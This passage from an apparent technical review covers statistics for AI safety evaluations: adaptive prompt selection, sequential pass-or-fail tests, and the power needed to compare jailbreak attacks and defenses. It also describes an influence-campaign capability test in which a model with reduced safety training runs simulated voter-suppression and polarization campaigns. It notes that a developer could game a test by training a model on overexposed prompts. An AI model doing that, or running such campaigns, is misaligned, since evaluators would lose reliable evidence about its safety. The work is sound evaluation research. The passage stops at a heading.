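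*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,815 medical exam questions calibrated on more than 40,000 students. In simulation, reaching a standard error of 0.316 took 58 questions when they were chosen adaptively and 89 when they were chosen at random. The 38 real models tested next needed between 23 and 73 questions. OpenAI's o1 needed the most, because its estimated ability was 2.42 and the hardest question in the bank had a difficulty of only 1.44.

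This problem would be much worse in a saturated safety test. A model at θ = 4.6 would need about 1,000 prompts with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 to reach a standard error of 0.3. Tests that stop at a target precision therefore also need a maximum length, and the tester should report the standard error reached.

The calculated standard error can be too small. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) calibrated five general benchmarks on more than 3,000 models and limited each test to between 30 and 500 questions. When they stopped at a standard error of 0.1, the estimates should have differed from the full-bank abilities by about 0.08 on average, but on three of the five benchmarks the difference was 0.15 to 0.16. Part of the excess arose because they used different formulas for the short and full tests. With matching formulas, the difference fell to 0.09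 on one of the three but was still about 0.14 on the other two. Safety calibrations use far fewer models, so their standard errors are probably best read as minimums.

If the goal is a ranking, the test can stop once the models are far enough apart. Balkır and colleagues calculate the probability that model 1 is better than model 2 as

P(θ₁ > θ₂) = Φ((θ̂₁ − θ̂₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With standard errors of 0.3, two estimates have to be 0.83 apart for 95% confidence. The program keeps testing only the neighboring models it can't yet separate, and favors the cheaper one of each pair. This took 32% fewer items than giving every model the same number, with a slightly less accurate ranking. When the program was confident about a pair, it had the order right 99% of the time. But it reported 51% of pairs as ties, compared with 26% when the researchers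 used all the data. A test that only has to give a pass-or-fail verdict can often stop sooner.

### Restricting the choice of prompts

Six prompts can't cover AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories, however well they rank the models. One way to enforce coverage is to choose the most informative prompt from the category furthest below its quota. This reduces precision somewhat, because the most informative prompt overall will often be in another category.

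Some prompts belong in every test even though they provide almost no information. Zheng and colleagues point out that models can succeed on complex questions while lacking basic safety-critical knowledge, and they propose a core set of questions that every model must pass. A refusal test could also include a few blunt requests about the most severe harms. An adaptive program would almost never choose these for a strong model, so the tester has to add them by hand.

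Without some randomness, the program also uses certain prompts far too often. Every test that starts from the same estimate has the same first prompt. The second prompt is one of two and the third is one of at most four, so the first three positions use at most seven prompts. A developer who identified those prompts could train a model on them, a risk Balkır and colleagues also raise.

Zheng's team chose the first question at random, which wastes one question at most. Li and colleagues chose each later question at random from the five most informative. On average, two models then shared only 11% to 24% of their questions, and the average exposure rate, the share of tests in which a question appears, stayed below 12%. The average can be low even if nearly every model gets a few of the same questions, so it is safer to cap each prompt's exposure rate. For example, the program could skip any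 prompt that has already appeared in a fifth of the tests.

These limits work only with a large pool of questions. On two MMLU subjects with 77 and 84 questions, Li's program had to give every model every question to try to reach a standard error of 0.1.

### Scores from different prompts

Raw percentages are misleading when models have answered different prompts. In Zheng's adaptive test, Qwen2.5-3B answered 62.5% of its questions correctly and the larger Qwen2.5-7B only 43.5%. But the larger model had the higher estimated ability and did better on the full question bank (53.0% against 46.1%).

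Readers usually want a percentage score. Li's team produced one by combining the tested model's actual responses with a fitted statistical model's predictions for the questions the tested model wasn't asked. These scores were, on average, within 2 to 5 percentage points of the scores from the full benchmarks. But on the HellaSwag benchmark, the test used about 41 of 5,600 questions, so more than 99% of the score came from predictions. A company that publishes a safety score calculated this way should disclose the method.

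Adaptive scores also depend more on the calibration, because a mistake in a prompt's difficulty affects only the models that were given the prompt, whereas in a fixed set it affects every model's estimate in much the same way. If the hardest prompts are 0.3 units easier than their fitted difficulties, only the strongest models get inflated estimates.

### When a fixed set is better

A fixed set is usually the better choice for a public leaderboard, where people want to compare responses to the same prompts and check the scores themselves. It also suits developers comparing similar versions of one model, since the same prompts will be informative for all of them. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend running the full benchmark when it is small or the evaluation is a one-off, because calibration isn't worth the effort. In the study by Balkır's team, the savings made up for the effort of calibration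 after about 70 model evaluations.

Speed can matter as much as the number of prompts. A tester can send all the prompts in a fixed set at once, but a program that chooses each prompt from the answers so far has to wait for a verdict before it sends the next one, which is slow if the judge is a person.

The case for adaptive testing is stronger when new models differ from the ones used for calibration. Balkır's team calibrated on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked one model each from Mistral, Qwen and Amazon. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, averaged 0.76 for the adaptive method and 0.63 for a fixed set of discriminating items. The fixed set ranked the models correctly on some measures and in nearly reverse order on others. This is weak evidence, because with only three models, getting one pair wrong lowers tau from 1 to 0.33.

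### Random responses, conversations and agents

An adaptive test selects prompts with close to a 50% chance of a safe response, where verdicts are least repeatable. If the model's responses vary randomly between runs, two runs will disagree half the time on a prompt with a 50% chance of a safe response, compared with about 2% of the time on one with a 99% chance. One changed verdict can also change which prompts come next. In the five-prompt example, an unsafe response to C would have led to B instead of D. The standard error accounts for this randomness, but nobody can check the result by comparing two runs prompt by prompt.

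Both safety studies simulated adaptive testing with previously collected responses. The short and full tests therefore shared the same random verdicts, which makes them agree better than two separate runs would. Zheng's team ran the adaptive test separately and found a correlation of 0.988 with the abilities estimated from the full question bank, but they used multiple-choice questions at temperature zero, where randomness is small.

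One remedy is to send each chosen prompt several times and use the share of safe responses as the score. Balkır and colleagues extended the method to scores between 0 and 1, for which the information is μ(1 − μ)/k, where μ is the expected score and k measures the noise. Averaging ten independent responses would reduce k from 1 to 0.1 and give ten times the information. If the model mostly gives the same response each time, k stays close to 1, and a program set to k = 0.1 will stop far too early.

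The method assumes that a model's responses are independent given its ability, so each prompt needs a fresh conversation. When an attack takes several turns, the tester can treat the whole conversation as one item with one verdict. But if the attacker reacts to the model's replies, each model faces a different conversation, and a single difficulty rating may not fit all of them. It may help to define the item as the attacker's program and its goal, and to calibrate it over repeated conversations.

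Agent tasks, in which a model uses tools for a longer job, are slow as well. Forty one-hour tasks take 40 hours one after another, but an hour if the tester can run them all at once. Multistage testing is a compromise that adapts after each block of tasks instead of each task, so four blocks of ten would take four hours if the tasks within each block ran at once. An agent can also fail to cause harm because it lacked the skill to finish the task. Its score then mixes safety with incompetence, and the program may choose harder tasks because of the incompetence.

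## Choosing prompts for a pass-or-fail decision

Some safety tests only need to show whether a model meets a cut score, such as a minimum rate of safe responses required for release. The tester then needs prompts that separate models just above that score from models just below it. These prompts are the same for every model, regardless of its ability.

### Picking prompts at the cut

*A Practitioner's Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing* (Thompson, 2007) divides the ways of choosing questions into two groups. Estimate-based selection picks the question with the most information at the current ability estimate, as in an ordinary adaptive test. Cutscore-based selection, which Spray and Reckase studied in the 1990s, picks the question with the most information at the cutscore.

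The exact formula used to pick the most informative questions hardly matters. *Effects of Item-Selection Criteria on Classification Testing* (Lin and Spray, 2000) compared Fisher information at the cut score with two more elaborate measures, using 100,000 simulated test-takers per condition. At one cut score, tests using the three measures needed an average of 64.7, 64.7 and 65.7 questions, and each classified about 94.5% of test-takers correctly.

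Because the cutoff is fixed, the tester can rank all the prompts before testing any model. The tester can also send many prompts at once and have a person judge the responses in order, stopping as soon as the verdict is clear. The drawback is that every model gets the same prompts, so the prompts become overexposed. Lin and Spray reduced overexposure by drawing at random from groups of five or ten similarly ranked questions, but this made the test longer.

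### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a way to decide when the evidence is strong enough to stop. Its first use was in quality control, to check whether enough of a factory's products met their specifications. For a safety test, the tester starts by marking out an indifference zone, a range around the cut in which either verdict would be acceptable. Let p₁ be the chance of a safe response from a model at the zone's lower edge, and p₂ the chance from a model at its upper edge. The program keeps a running total, the log-likelihood ratio, which starts at zero:

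- A safe response adds ln(p₂/p₁).
- An unsafe response adds ln[(1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁)], which is negative.

The model passes when the total reaches ln[(1 − β)/α] and fails when the total drops to ln[β/(1 − α)]. The test continues while the total is between these limits. Here α is the accepted chance of passing a model at the lower edge, and β is the accepted chance of failing a model at the upper edge.

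Suppose every prompt has a discrimination of 1, the zone extends 0.5 units of ability on either side of the cut, and both error limits are 5%. The total then has to reach either 2.94 (ln 19) or −2.94.

| Prompts | Safe response adds | Unsafe response subtracts | Fewest prompts for a pass | Average for a model at the upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty at the cut | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6 | about 22 |
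| Three units easier | 0.05 | 0.95 | 60 | about 134 |

With prompts at the cut, the test ends when safe responses outnumber unsafe ones by six, or the reverse. With the easier prompts, a model needs at least 60 safe responses to pass, even if it gives no unsafe ones, and each unsafe response raises that number by about 19.

A fixed-length test with prompts at the cut would need 43 prompts to keep both error rates below 5%, about twice the sequential test's average. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test, as long as the true value is one of the two being compared. For a model exactly at the cut, the average rises to 36 prompts, and about 29% of tests run past 43, so the test needs a maximum length. Exam programs often force a verdict at that point, but a model at the cut is equally likely to pass or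 fail, so a safety test should probably report "undecided" instead. The test also needs a minimum length so that it covers enough kinds of harm.

Prompts at the cut aren't quite optimal for a model far away from it. If a model is three units above the cut, prompts halfway between the two would lead to a decision in about five responses, compared with about seven for prompts at the cut. But the tester would have to know roughly where the model was, and would save only about two prompts. Tests are longest for models near the cut, and prompts at the cut are the right choice for those models.

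### Length and accuracy in simulations

*Termination Criteria for Computerized Classification Testing* (Thompson, 2011) simulated 10,000 test-takers for each design, with a bank of 500 questions. The fixed tests used the questions with the most information at the pass-or-fail cutoff. The confidence-interval test stopped once a 95% interval around the ability estimate no longer contained the cutoff.

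| Test | Average number of questions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 50 questions | 50 | 93.6% |
| Fixed, 100 questions | 100 | 95.2% |
| Fixed, 200 questions | 200 | 96.1% |
| Confidence interval | 52 | 95.7% |
| Wald's test, zone of ±0.3 | 39 | 95.7% |
| Wald's test, zone of ±0.2 | 56 | 96.2% |

The width of the zone strongly affects test length but has little effect on accuracy. Eggen (2008) found this in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Educational Testing*, using 250 mathematics questions and a limit of 25 per test. Roughly doubling the width cut the average length from 23.2 questions to 11.4, while accuracy stayed between 95% and 96%.

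However, actual error rates can exceed the stated limits. When Thompson set both limits for 99% accuracy in a second simulation, the highest accuracy was 96.0%. The likely reason is that the limits apply only to test-takers at or beyond the edges of the zone. With a zone of ±0.2, about 14% of the simulated test-takers were inside it, where mistakes are more common. The problem could be worse for AI models, because developers have little reason to keep improving a model's score once it passes, so models may cluster just above a well-known cut. Thompson recommends choosing the zone's width by simulation, with a realistic question bank and distribution of abilities.

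These simulations also assume that the tester knows each question's difficulty and discrimination. According to Thompson's earlier guide, Spray and Reckase found that random errors in these values made tests longer without making the verdicts worse. Errors in one direction are more dangerous, and picking the prompts with the highest estimated discrimination tends to produce them. In the worked example, if the program uses a discrimination of 2 when the true value is 1, each response moves the total by 1.0 instead of 0.5, so a lead of three is enough for a verdict. A model at the lower edge would then pass about 18% of the time, above the 5% limit.

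The choice of statistical model can also change the effective cutoff. The guide describes a simulation by Reckase in which test-takers sometimes guessed correctly but the scoring model didn't account for guessing. Ignoring guessing had the same effect as lowering the cutoff by 1.5 units.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Equal error limits make sense only if the two mistakes are about equally bad. Wrongly passing a model could expose the public to harm, while wrongly failing one delays a useful product and costs its developer money. A tester who worries more about the first mistake can lower α and, to save prompts, raise β. With prompts at the cut, the worked example changes as follows:

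| Limit on wrong passes | Limit on wrong fails | Lead needed to pass | Lead needed to fail | Average prompts, upper edge | Average prompts, lower edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 6 | 6 | 22 | 22 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 | 5 | 32 | 20 |
| 1% | 1% | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

In the second row, most of the extra testing falls on the safer model, which has to build up a larger lead.

The tester can also choose the required lead directly from how much worse a wrong pass would be than a wrong fail. If the model is equally likely to be at either edge beforehand, a lead of six safe responses makes the upper edge about 20 times as likely as the lower one. Passing the model at that point is reasonable if a wrong pass is at most 20 times as bad as a wrong fail. If it is 100 times as bad, the lead has to be ten. Nobody can say exactly how bad either mistake would be, but writing down a ratio at least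 gives critics something specific to dispute.

Treating every wrong pass as equally bad is also crude. Thompson's guide points out that licensing a doctor who falls slightly below the standard is much less worrying than licensing one who falls far below it. Wald's test already partly accounts for this, since a model well below the zone is much less likely to pass than one at its edge.

### Setting the cut in terms of behavior

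A regulator or a company's board would not know what a cut of θ = 4.6 means. Truong and Koyejo point out that even specialists can read an ability value as a real property of the model, as its average result over many similar tests, or as a mere summary of its responses. A cut is easier to defend if it is based on a requirement for the model's behavior. *Lumos* (2025), which proposes a system for certifying language models, gives the example of requiring at least a 0.99 chance of a safe response on a defined distribution of prompts meant to draw out harm.

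With the reference prompts from the earlier example (difficulty 0, discrimination 1), that requirement puts the cut at 4.6. A zone of 0.5 units on either side runs from 98.4% to 99.4% safe responses. A product that gets 10,000 requests like these a day would give about 164 unsafe responses at the lower end of the zone and 61 at the upper end. The people who set the standard can discuss whether either verdict would be acceptable for every model in that range. If not, they need a narrower zone and a longer test.

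Real reference prompts vary in difficulty, so the tester has to average their curves and set the cut at the ability where the average reaches 99%. If 90 of 100 reference prompts have a difficulty of 0 and the other 10 have a difficulty of 3, the cut is 5.6, compared with 4.6 if all 100 had a difficulty of 0. A model at the higher cut gives unsafe responses to about 0.4% of the easier prompts and nearly 7% of the harder ones. Testers should report both rates when they defend the cut, because the average hides the higher one.

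The tester can also check the cut against models whose safety is known from other evidence. Thompson's guide describes a similar approach for professional licensing, comparing the answers of licensed practitioners with those of students. This approach needs no fitted abilities, which helps when there are few models. Suppose acceptable models respond safely to a prompt 80% of the time and unacceptable models 30% of the time. With 5% error limits, four safe responses in a row to prompts like this are enough for a pass. If the rates were 60% and 50%, a pass would take 17 safe responses in a row. Finding independent evidence about which models are acceptable is the hard part.

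Testing the required behavior directly avoids the ability scale. To show with 95% confidence that a model is at least 99% safe, a tester can draw 299 random reference prompts and require a safe response to every one. But a model that is 99.5% safe would pass only 22% of the time. Wald's test is less strict, but on these prompts it would take about 610 responses on average for a model at the upper edge of the zone. Using prompts at the cut would reduce that average to 22 responses, if the fitted curves hold over a range of 4.6 units. A reasonable compromise is to use these harder prompts for routine decisions and occasionally run the direct test to check that the harder prompts still correspond to the same behavior.

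### Correcting the cut for the judge's mistakes

A strict bar on easy prompts is also very sensitive to errors by the judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, start from the assumption that a model's failure rate is too high and certify it only if the data show otherwise. People label a small set of responses, which reveals how often the judge flags unsafe responses (t) and safe ones (f). If the highest acceptable failure rate is r, the judge should flag this share of responses from a model exactly at the limit:

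r′ = f + (t − f)r

For example, if a judge flags 90% of unsafe responses and 2% of safe ones, a limit of 1% on unsafe responses becomes a limit of 2.9% on flagged responses. Feng and colleagues then lower this limit to allow for random error, including error in the estimates of t and f. With 10,000 judged responses and 1,000 human labels, 10 of them for unsafe responses, the limit drops to about 2.1%. A perfectly safe model would be flagged about 2% of the time, so it could easily fail. Most of the random error comes from the estimate of f, so extra human labels would help the tester more than extra prompts.

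The same judge's errors affect results much less when the prompts are at the cut. A model at the cut gives unsafe responses to half of these prompts, and the judge would flag 46% of its responses. That shifts the model's apparent ability by only 0.16 units, compared with 1.1 units in the example with the 1% limit. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because judges probably make more mistakes on responses to borderline prompts.

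### A risk tier for influence campaigns

The influence-campaign result for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that a high score can still leave a pass-or-fail decision inconclusive. Anthropic has two tiers for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. Tier 2 requires the ability to run deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

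In the test, a version of the model with reduced safety training runs a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms, which ban accounts and limit posting. In one scenario the model tries to discourage a candidate's voters, and in the other it tries to inflame social divisions. The table gives the median score out of 32 points (higher is more dangerous) from eight attempts at the highest difficulty.

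| Model | Voter suppression | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Anthropic made the test harder for the release of Opus 5 in July 2026. For example, models had to find phone numbers and email addresses for their fake accounts, and the campaign's objective could change partway through. By September 1, Mythos 5.1 had scored close to the maximum and in the Tier 2 range.

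Saturation alone is a weak reason to call such a result inconclusive. On an exam with a pass mark of 60%, a score of 95% is a clear pass, even if the exam can't show how much more the student knows. A score near the ceiling is inconclusive only if a model short of Tier 2 could score about as high. Anthropic suggests that one could when it writes that the test no longer clearly distinguishes capability levels near the threshold. The Opus 5 result gives this some support, because the model scored 26.0 on polarization even though Anthropic judged that it would need substantial human direction in a real campaign. That score is only six points below the maximum, which leaves little room to locate the boundary of Tier 2. The test could locate it better with harder tasks that a model right at the boundary would complete about half the time.

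They wouldn't help with Anthropic's other reason for doubt, that Claude simulated the campaign's targets. Tier 2 depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and whether their changed beliefs last, which no score against simulated users can establish. The next version of the test needs evidence from people, or at least evidence that the simulated users react as people do.

Meanwhile, the company has to decide which safeguards to use. If wrongly ruling out Tier 2 is the worse mistake, the cautious course is to treat the model as Tier 2 until a better test rules it out. Anthropic didn't treat the model as Tier 2, but it said it was strengthening its mitigations while developing a new test. The fully trained model also refused both tasks, which reduces the harm from a wrong verdict as long as nobody gets around the refusals. The same question came up again within weeks, when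 Anthropic reported on September 22 that Claude Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 on this test and only slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

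## Statistical power for comparing attacks and defenses

When testers compare two defenses, both scores are uncertain, and a test that is too small will often miss a real difference. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Testers conventionally plan for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good defenses. The same calculations apply when comparing two attacks on one model.

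### How many responses a comparison needs

Suppose two defenses are 0.5 logits apart. A logit is one unit of log-odds, which equals one unit of ability when the discrimination is 1. The tester gives each defense its own random sample of prompts. If the defenses' chances of a safe response are p₁ and p₂, each one needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% error limit, counting mistakes in both directions, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power.

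If every prompt's difficulty is midway between the two defenses' abilities, the stronger defense responds safely 56.2% of the time and the weaker one 43.8%. The gap is 0.124 and the variances add up to 0.492, so each defense needs about 250 responses. On prompts easy enough that the stronger defense responds safely 99.0% of the time, the weaker one does so 98.4% of the time. The gap is 0.0064 and the variances add up to 0.026, so each defense needs about 5,000 responses.

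| Safe responses, stronger defense | Safe responses, weaker defense | Responses needed per defense |
|---|---|---|
| 56.2% | 43.8% | about 250 |
| 90.0% | 84.5% | about 580 |
| 99.0% | 98.4% | about 5,000 |

The easy prompts have about a nineteenth of the variance, which increases power, but they also have about a twentieth of the gap, which reduces power by more because the formula squares the gap.

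Public test sets are usually too small to compare models on easy prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that distinguishing a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% one takes about 4,670 prompts per model. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would detect that difference only 23% of the time, and HarmBench, with 400, only 19%. The two rates are about 0.7 logits apart. About 130 responses from each model would be enough to detect the same gap in logits if the prompts were chosen so that the two harm rates fell evenly on either side of 50%.

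This advantage holds when the defenses differ by a fixed number of logits, but it reverses when they differ by a fixed number of percentage points. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks on the memory of AI agents, estimates that detecting a 10-point difference takes about 80 runs per condition when the rates are 0% and 10%, but 450 when they are 50% and 60%.

Some defenses may behave more like the second case. A filter might block 20% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, whatever the prompt. On prompts where the attack succeeds half the time, the filter lowers that rate to 40%, and detecting the change takes about 385 responses with the filter and 385 without. On prompts where the attack succeeds 95% of the time, the rate drops to 76%, and about 50 of each are enough. The best prompts for testing this filter are ones that the unprotected model nearly always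 fails. A small pilot with both kinds of prompt would show which pattern fits a given defense.

### Giving both defenses the same prompts

In a paired design, both defenses get the same prompts. A pair of responses is discordant if exactly one of them is safe. Only discordant pairs show which defense is better, and McNemar's test checks whether they favor one defense by more than chance would explain.

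*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has a simple example from outside safety. Out of 20 tasks, a new method succeeds on 8 where the old one fails, and fails on 1 where the old one succeeds. The significance test uses only these nine tasks, because the methods get the same result on the other 11. If the methods were equally good, the nine would split 8 to 1 or more unevenly only 3.9% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold.

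To calculate how many prompts a paired test needs, the tester subtracts 2C from the sum of the variances in the formula above. C is the covariance, which measures how strongly the two defenses tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts. C is positive when difficulty varies, because both defenses tend to pass the easy prompts and fail the hard ones. If all prompts are equally hard, one defense's result doesn't help predict the other's, so C is zero and pairing doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed.

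In every row of this table, the two defenses are 0.5 logits apart and all prompts have a discrimination of 1. Difficulties are measured from the midpoint between the defenses.

| Difficulty of the prompts | Average scores | Prompts per defense, separate samples | Prompts, same for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the midpoint | 56.2% and 43.8% | 250 | 250 |
| Half 2 units easier, half 2 units harder | 52.6% and 47.4% | 1,410 | 600 |
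| Half 4 units easier, half 4 units harder | 50.4% and 49.6% | 49,400 | 3,590 |

The average scores in the last row are almost exactly 50%, although no single prompt has a success rate close to 50%. A tester therefore has to check the success rate of each prompt, because a set can average 50% and still separate the defenses very badly. Pairing removes most of the noise from varying difficulty, but it can't widen the tiny gap between the defenses on prompts they almost always pass or almost always fail.

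*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured how much pairing reduces the number of questions needed in 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard of general ability. Testing with separate samples would typically have required 2.15 times as many questions, according to a standard formula. Pairing will probably help less with a threshold-targeted set, because its prompts vary less in difficulty. It is still worthwhile, since it takes no extra effort and prevents one defense from getting an easier sample by luck.

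Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that gives about half as many prompts as needed. A paired test needs 1,028 prompts to tell a score of 65% from one of 60% when the responses have a correlation of 0.3. Multiplying the result of a single-score formula by 1 minus the correlation gives 515. Testers can catch the mistake by setting the correlation to zero, where the formula should give the same number of prompts per defense as a test with separate samples.

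Some safety studies ignore the pairing. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses against jailbreaks, uses tests designed for independent samples to compare success rates. This mistake is usually conservative, because it makes real differences harder to detect.

### More prompts or more samples per prompt

Testers can also collect several responses to each prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts in a paired comparison with K samples per prompt:

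n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/K] / δ²

Here δ is the average gap between the defenses, and ω² is the variance of that gap from prompt to prompt. Each σ² term is the variance of one defense's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Extra samples per prompt reduce only the σ² terms.

For example, suppose the prompts are near even odds and the average gap is again 12.4 percentage points, but the gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points.

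| Samples per prompt | Prompts needed | Responses per defense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 260 |
| 5 | 68 | 340 |
| 10 | 44 | 440 |

Even with unlimited samples per prompt, the tester would need about 20 prompts. For a fixed number of responses, new prompts are always at least as good as repeated samples of the same prompts. Repeated samples make sense when good prompts are scarce, for instance because an expert has to write and check each one.

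Repeated responses to each prompt may be especially useful for comparing similar systems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness of their responses usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference was 11 percentage points when the two models' scores were treated as separate samples with one response per problem. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging repeated responses reduced it to between 2 and 4 points. Wang studied only tests with correct answers, though. If two defenses fail on different kinds of requests, the difference between them would vary more from prompt to prompt (a larger ω²), and repeated responses would help less.

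The tester can leave ω² out of the calculation if the claim covers only the prompts in the test, but has to include it if the claim extends to similar prompts. NIST, the US standards agency, calls accuracy on the test prompts benchmark accuracy and accuracy across similar prompts generalized accuracy. Its guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), shows that the two need different estimates of uncertainty. It also describes regression models that split the variance into its sources and estimate each item's difficulty. For a threshold-targeted set, "similar prompts" means prompts that would have passed the same selection, a much narrower group than harmful requests in general.

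*The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and at least ten for deployment decisions, because using a single sample per prompt misclassified 7.6% of prompts. That advice suits a tester who needs the right verdict on each prompt, but a comparison of two averages can be reliable despite many wrong verdicts if there are enough prompts.

Evaluators who sample several responses per prompt have to state whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test of 328 prompts with five sampled responses each. Four prompts, or about 1.2%, produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Users receive responses, however, and the published figures aren't enough to calculate the rate among all 1,640 responses.

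Lowering the temperature to reduce noise is a bad idea. In an example from Miller, the chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model either always succeeds or always fails on each question, which triples the variance between questions. A prompt with a 55% chance of a safe response might become one that the model always passes, so a set of prompts chosen near the threshold at one temperature may not be near it at another.

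### Families of similar prompts

Ten rewordings of one request provide less evidence than ten different requests. The usual correction multiplies the required number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of rewordings and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the first example would need 475 responses instead of 250. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, which is equivalent to having a ninth as many questions.

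In a paired comparison, ρ is the correlation of the *gap* between the two systems among prompts of the same kind. It is often close to zero, but it can be large when one system is better at only certain kinds of prompts. Kotawala found an extreme case on MMLU-Pro, which has 14 subjects, where two models were 6.6 percentage points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect the difference. But the lead came mostly from particular subjects, which raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the test contains. A defense trained against one style of disguise could have the same problem if nearly all its advantage came from prompts in that style.

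A simple way to get realistic error bars is to draw whole families at random with replacement, recalculate the gap, and repeat this thousands of times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in this way instead of individual paraphrases. The method needs a good number of families, because a handful is too few to show how much families differ.

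Attacks that adapt to the model's replies are a harder case. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial would mean starting over with a different operator or random seed.

### Several comparisons at once

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models with 250 prompts each and reports significant differences in 14 of the 21 pairs, without correcting for multiple comparisons. If all seven models were equally safe, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about one significant difference by chance. Most of the 14 differences are probably real, but those close to the 5% threshold need a stricter test.

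The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 21 pairs, the worked example needs about 480 responses per defense instead of 250. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never stricter. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among all findings, which suits exploratory work. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, applies Holm's or the Benjamini–Hochberg method to every pair, so an author can't correct for only the reported comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to a single test of whether any of several models differ.

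Correcting for multiple comparisons can make it impossible for a small test to reach significance. *SkillShield* (2026) compares defenses for coding agents across eight malware families. A paired rank test on eight families can't give a p-value below 0.0078, which is just under the corrected limit of 0.01. If two defenses tie on even one family, the minimum rises to 0.016. In 11 comparisons, one defense did better on every family where the two differed, but the result still missed the limit. Testers should calculate the smallest possible p-value before the experiment, allowing for ties, and include more families or plan fewer comparisons if it is too high.

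### Small samples and extreme scores

All the sample sizes above rely on a normal approximation, which is poor for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this approximation on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model passes every prompt, the usual error bar has zero width, which would mean the tester is certain of the score.

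Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead of the normal approximation. For a defense that responds safely to 20 prompts out of 20, both give a lower limit of about 84%. Miller recommends the normal approximation for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well when there are thousands.

When safety rates are close to 100%, even a fairly large test has the statistical power of a small one, because a defense that is 99% safe gives only about four unsafe responses to 400 prompts.

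### An attack moves the threshold

An attack makes a model less likely to respond safely, as if it lowered the model's ability. Prompts that get safe responses about half the time without the attack may therefore get almost none under it. Suppose an attack lowers both defenses in the worked example by four units. On the prompts midway between them, the defenses' rates of safe responses fall from 56.2% and 43.8% to 2.3% and 1.4%. Telling the defenses apart then takes about 3,600 responses from each.

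The best prompts for this comparison are four units easier. Without the attack, both defenses respond safely to them about 98% of the time, so these prompts would look saturated in an ordinary refusal test. A tester who discarded all the easy prompts would therefore lose the most useful ones for this comparison.

Real attacks don't change the difficulty of every prompt by the same amount. A fictional framing might help an attacker get instructions but not copyrighted text. Subtracting a constant from difficulties measured without the attack therefore gives only a rough estimate, and the tester should measure them again under the conditions of the comparison. This should be done with both defenses, because selecting prompts against only one would bias the result. The final comparison should again use fresh responses.

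Each attack lowers a model's refusal threshold, so to compare two attacks on the same model, the tester needs prompts with difficulties between the two lowered thresholds. If one attack is far stronger, the tester needs very few responses to these prompts to tell the attacks apart. Testing many attacks of different strengths requires prompts with a wider range of difficulties, or a separate set of prompts for each group of similar attacks.

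An attack that often succeeds can still be a poor way to compare defenses if it works almost as well on safe models as on unsafe ones. Kaur considers an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If the attack instead succeeds 85% of the time against safe models, one failure raises the odds by only 50%, and five failures in a row raise them less than one failure of the first attack.

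### When attack success rates are comparable

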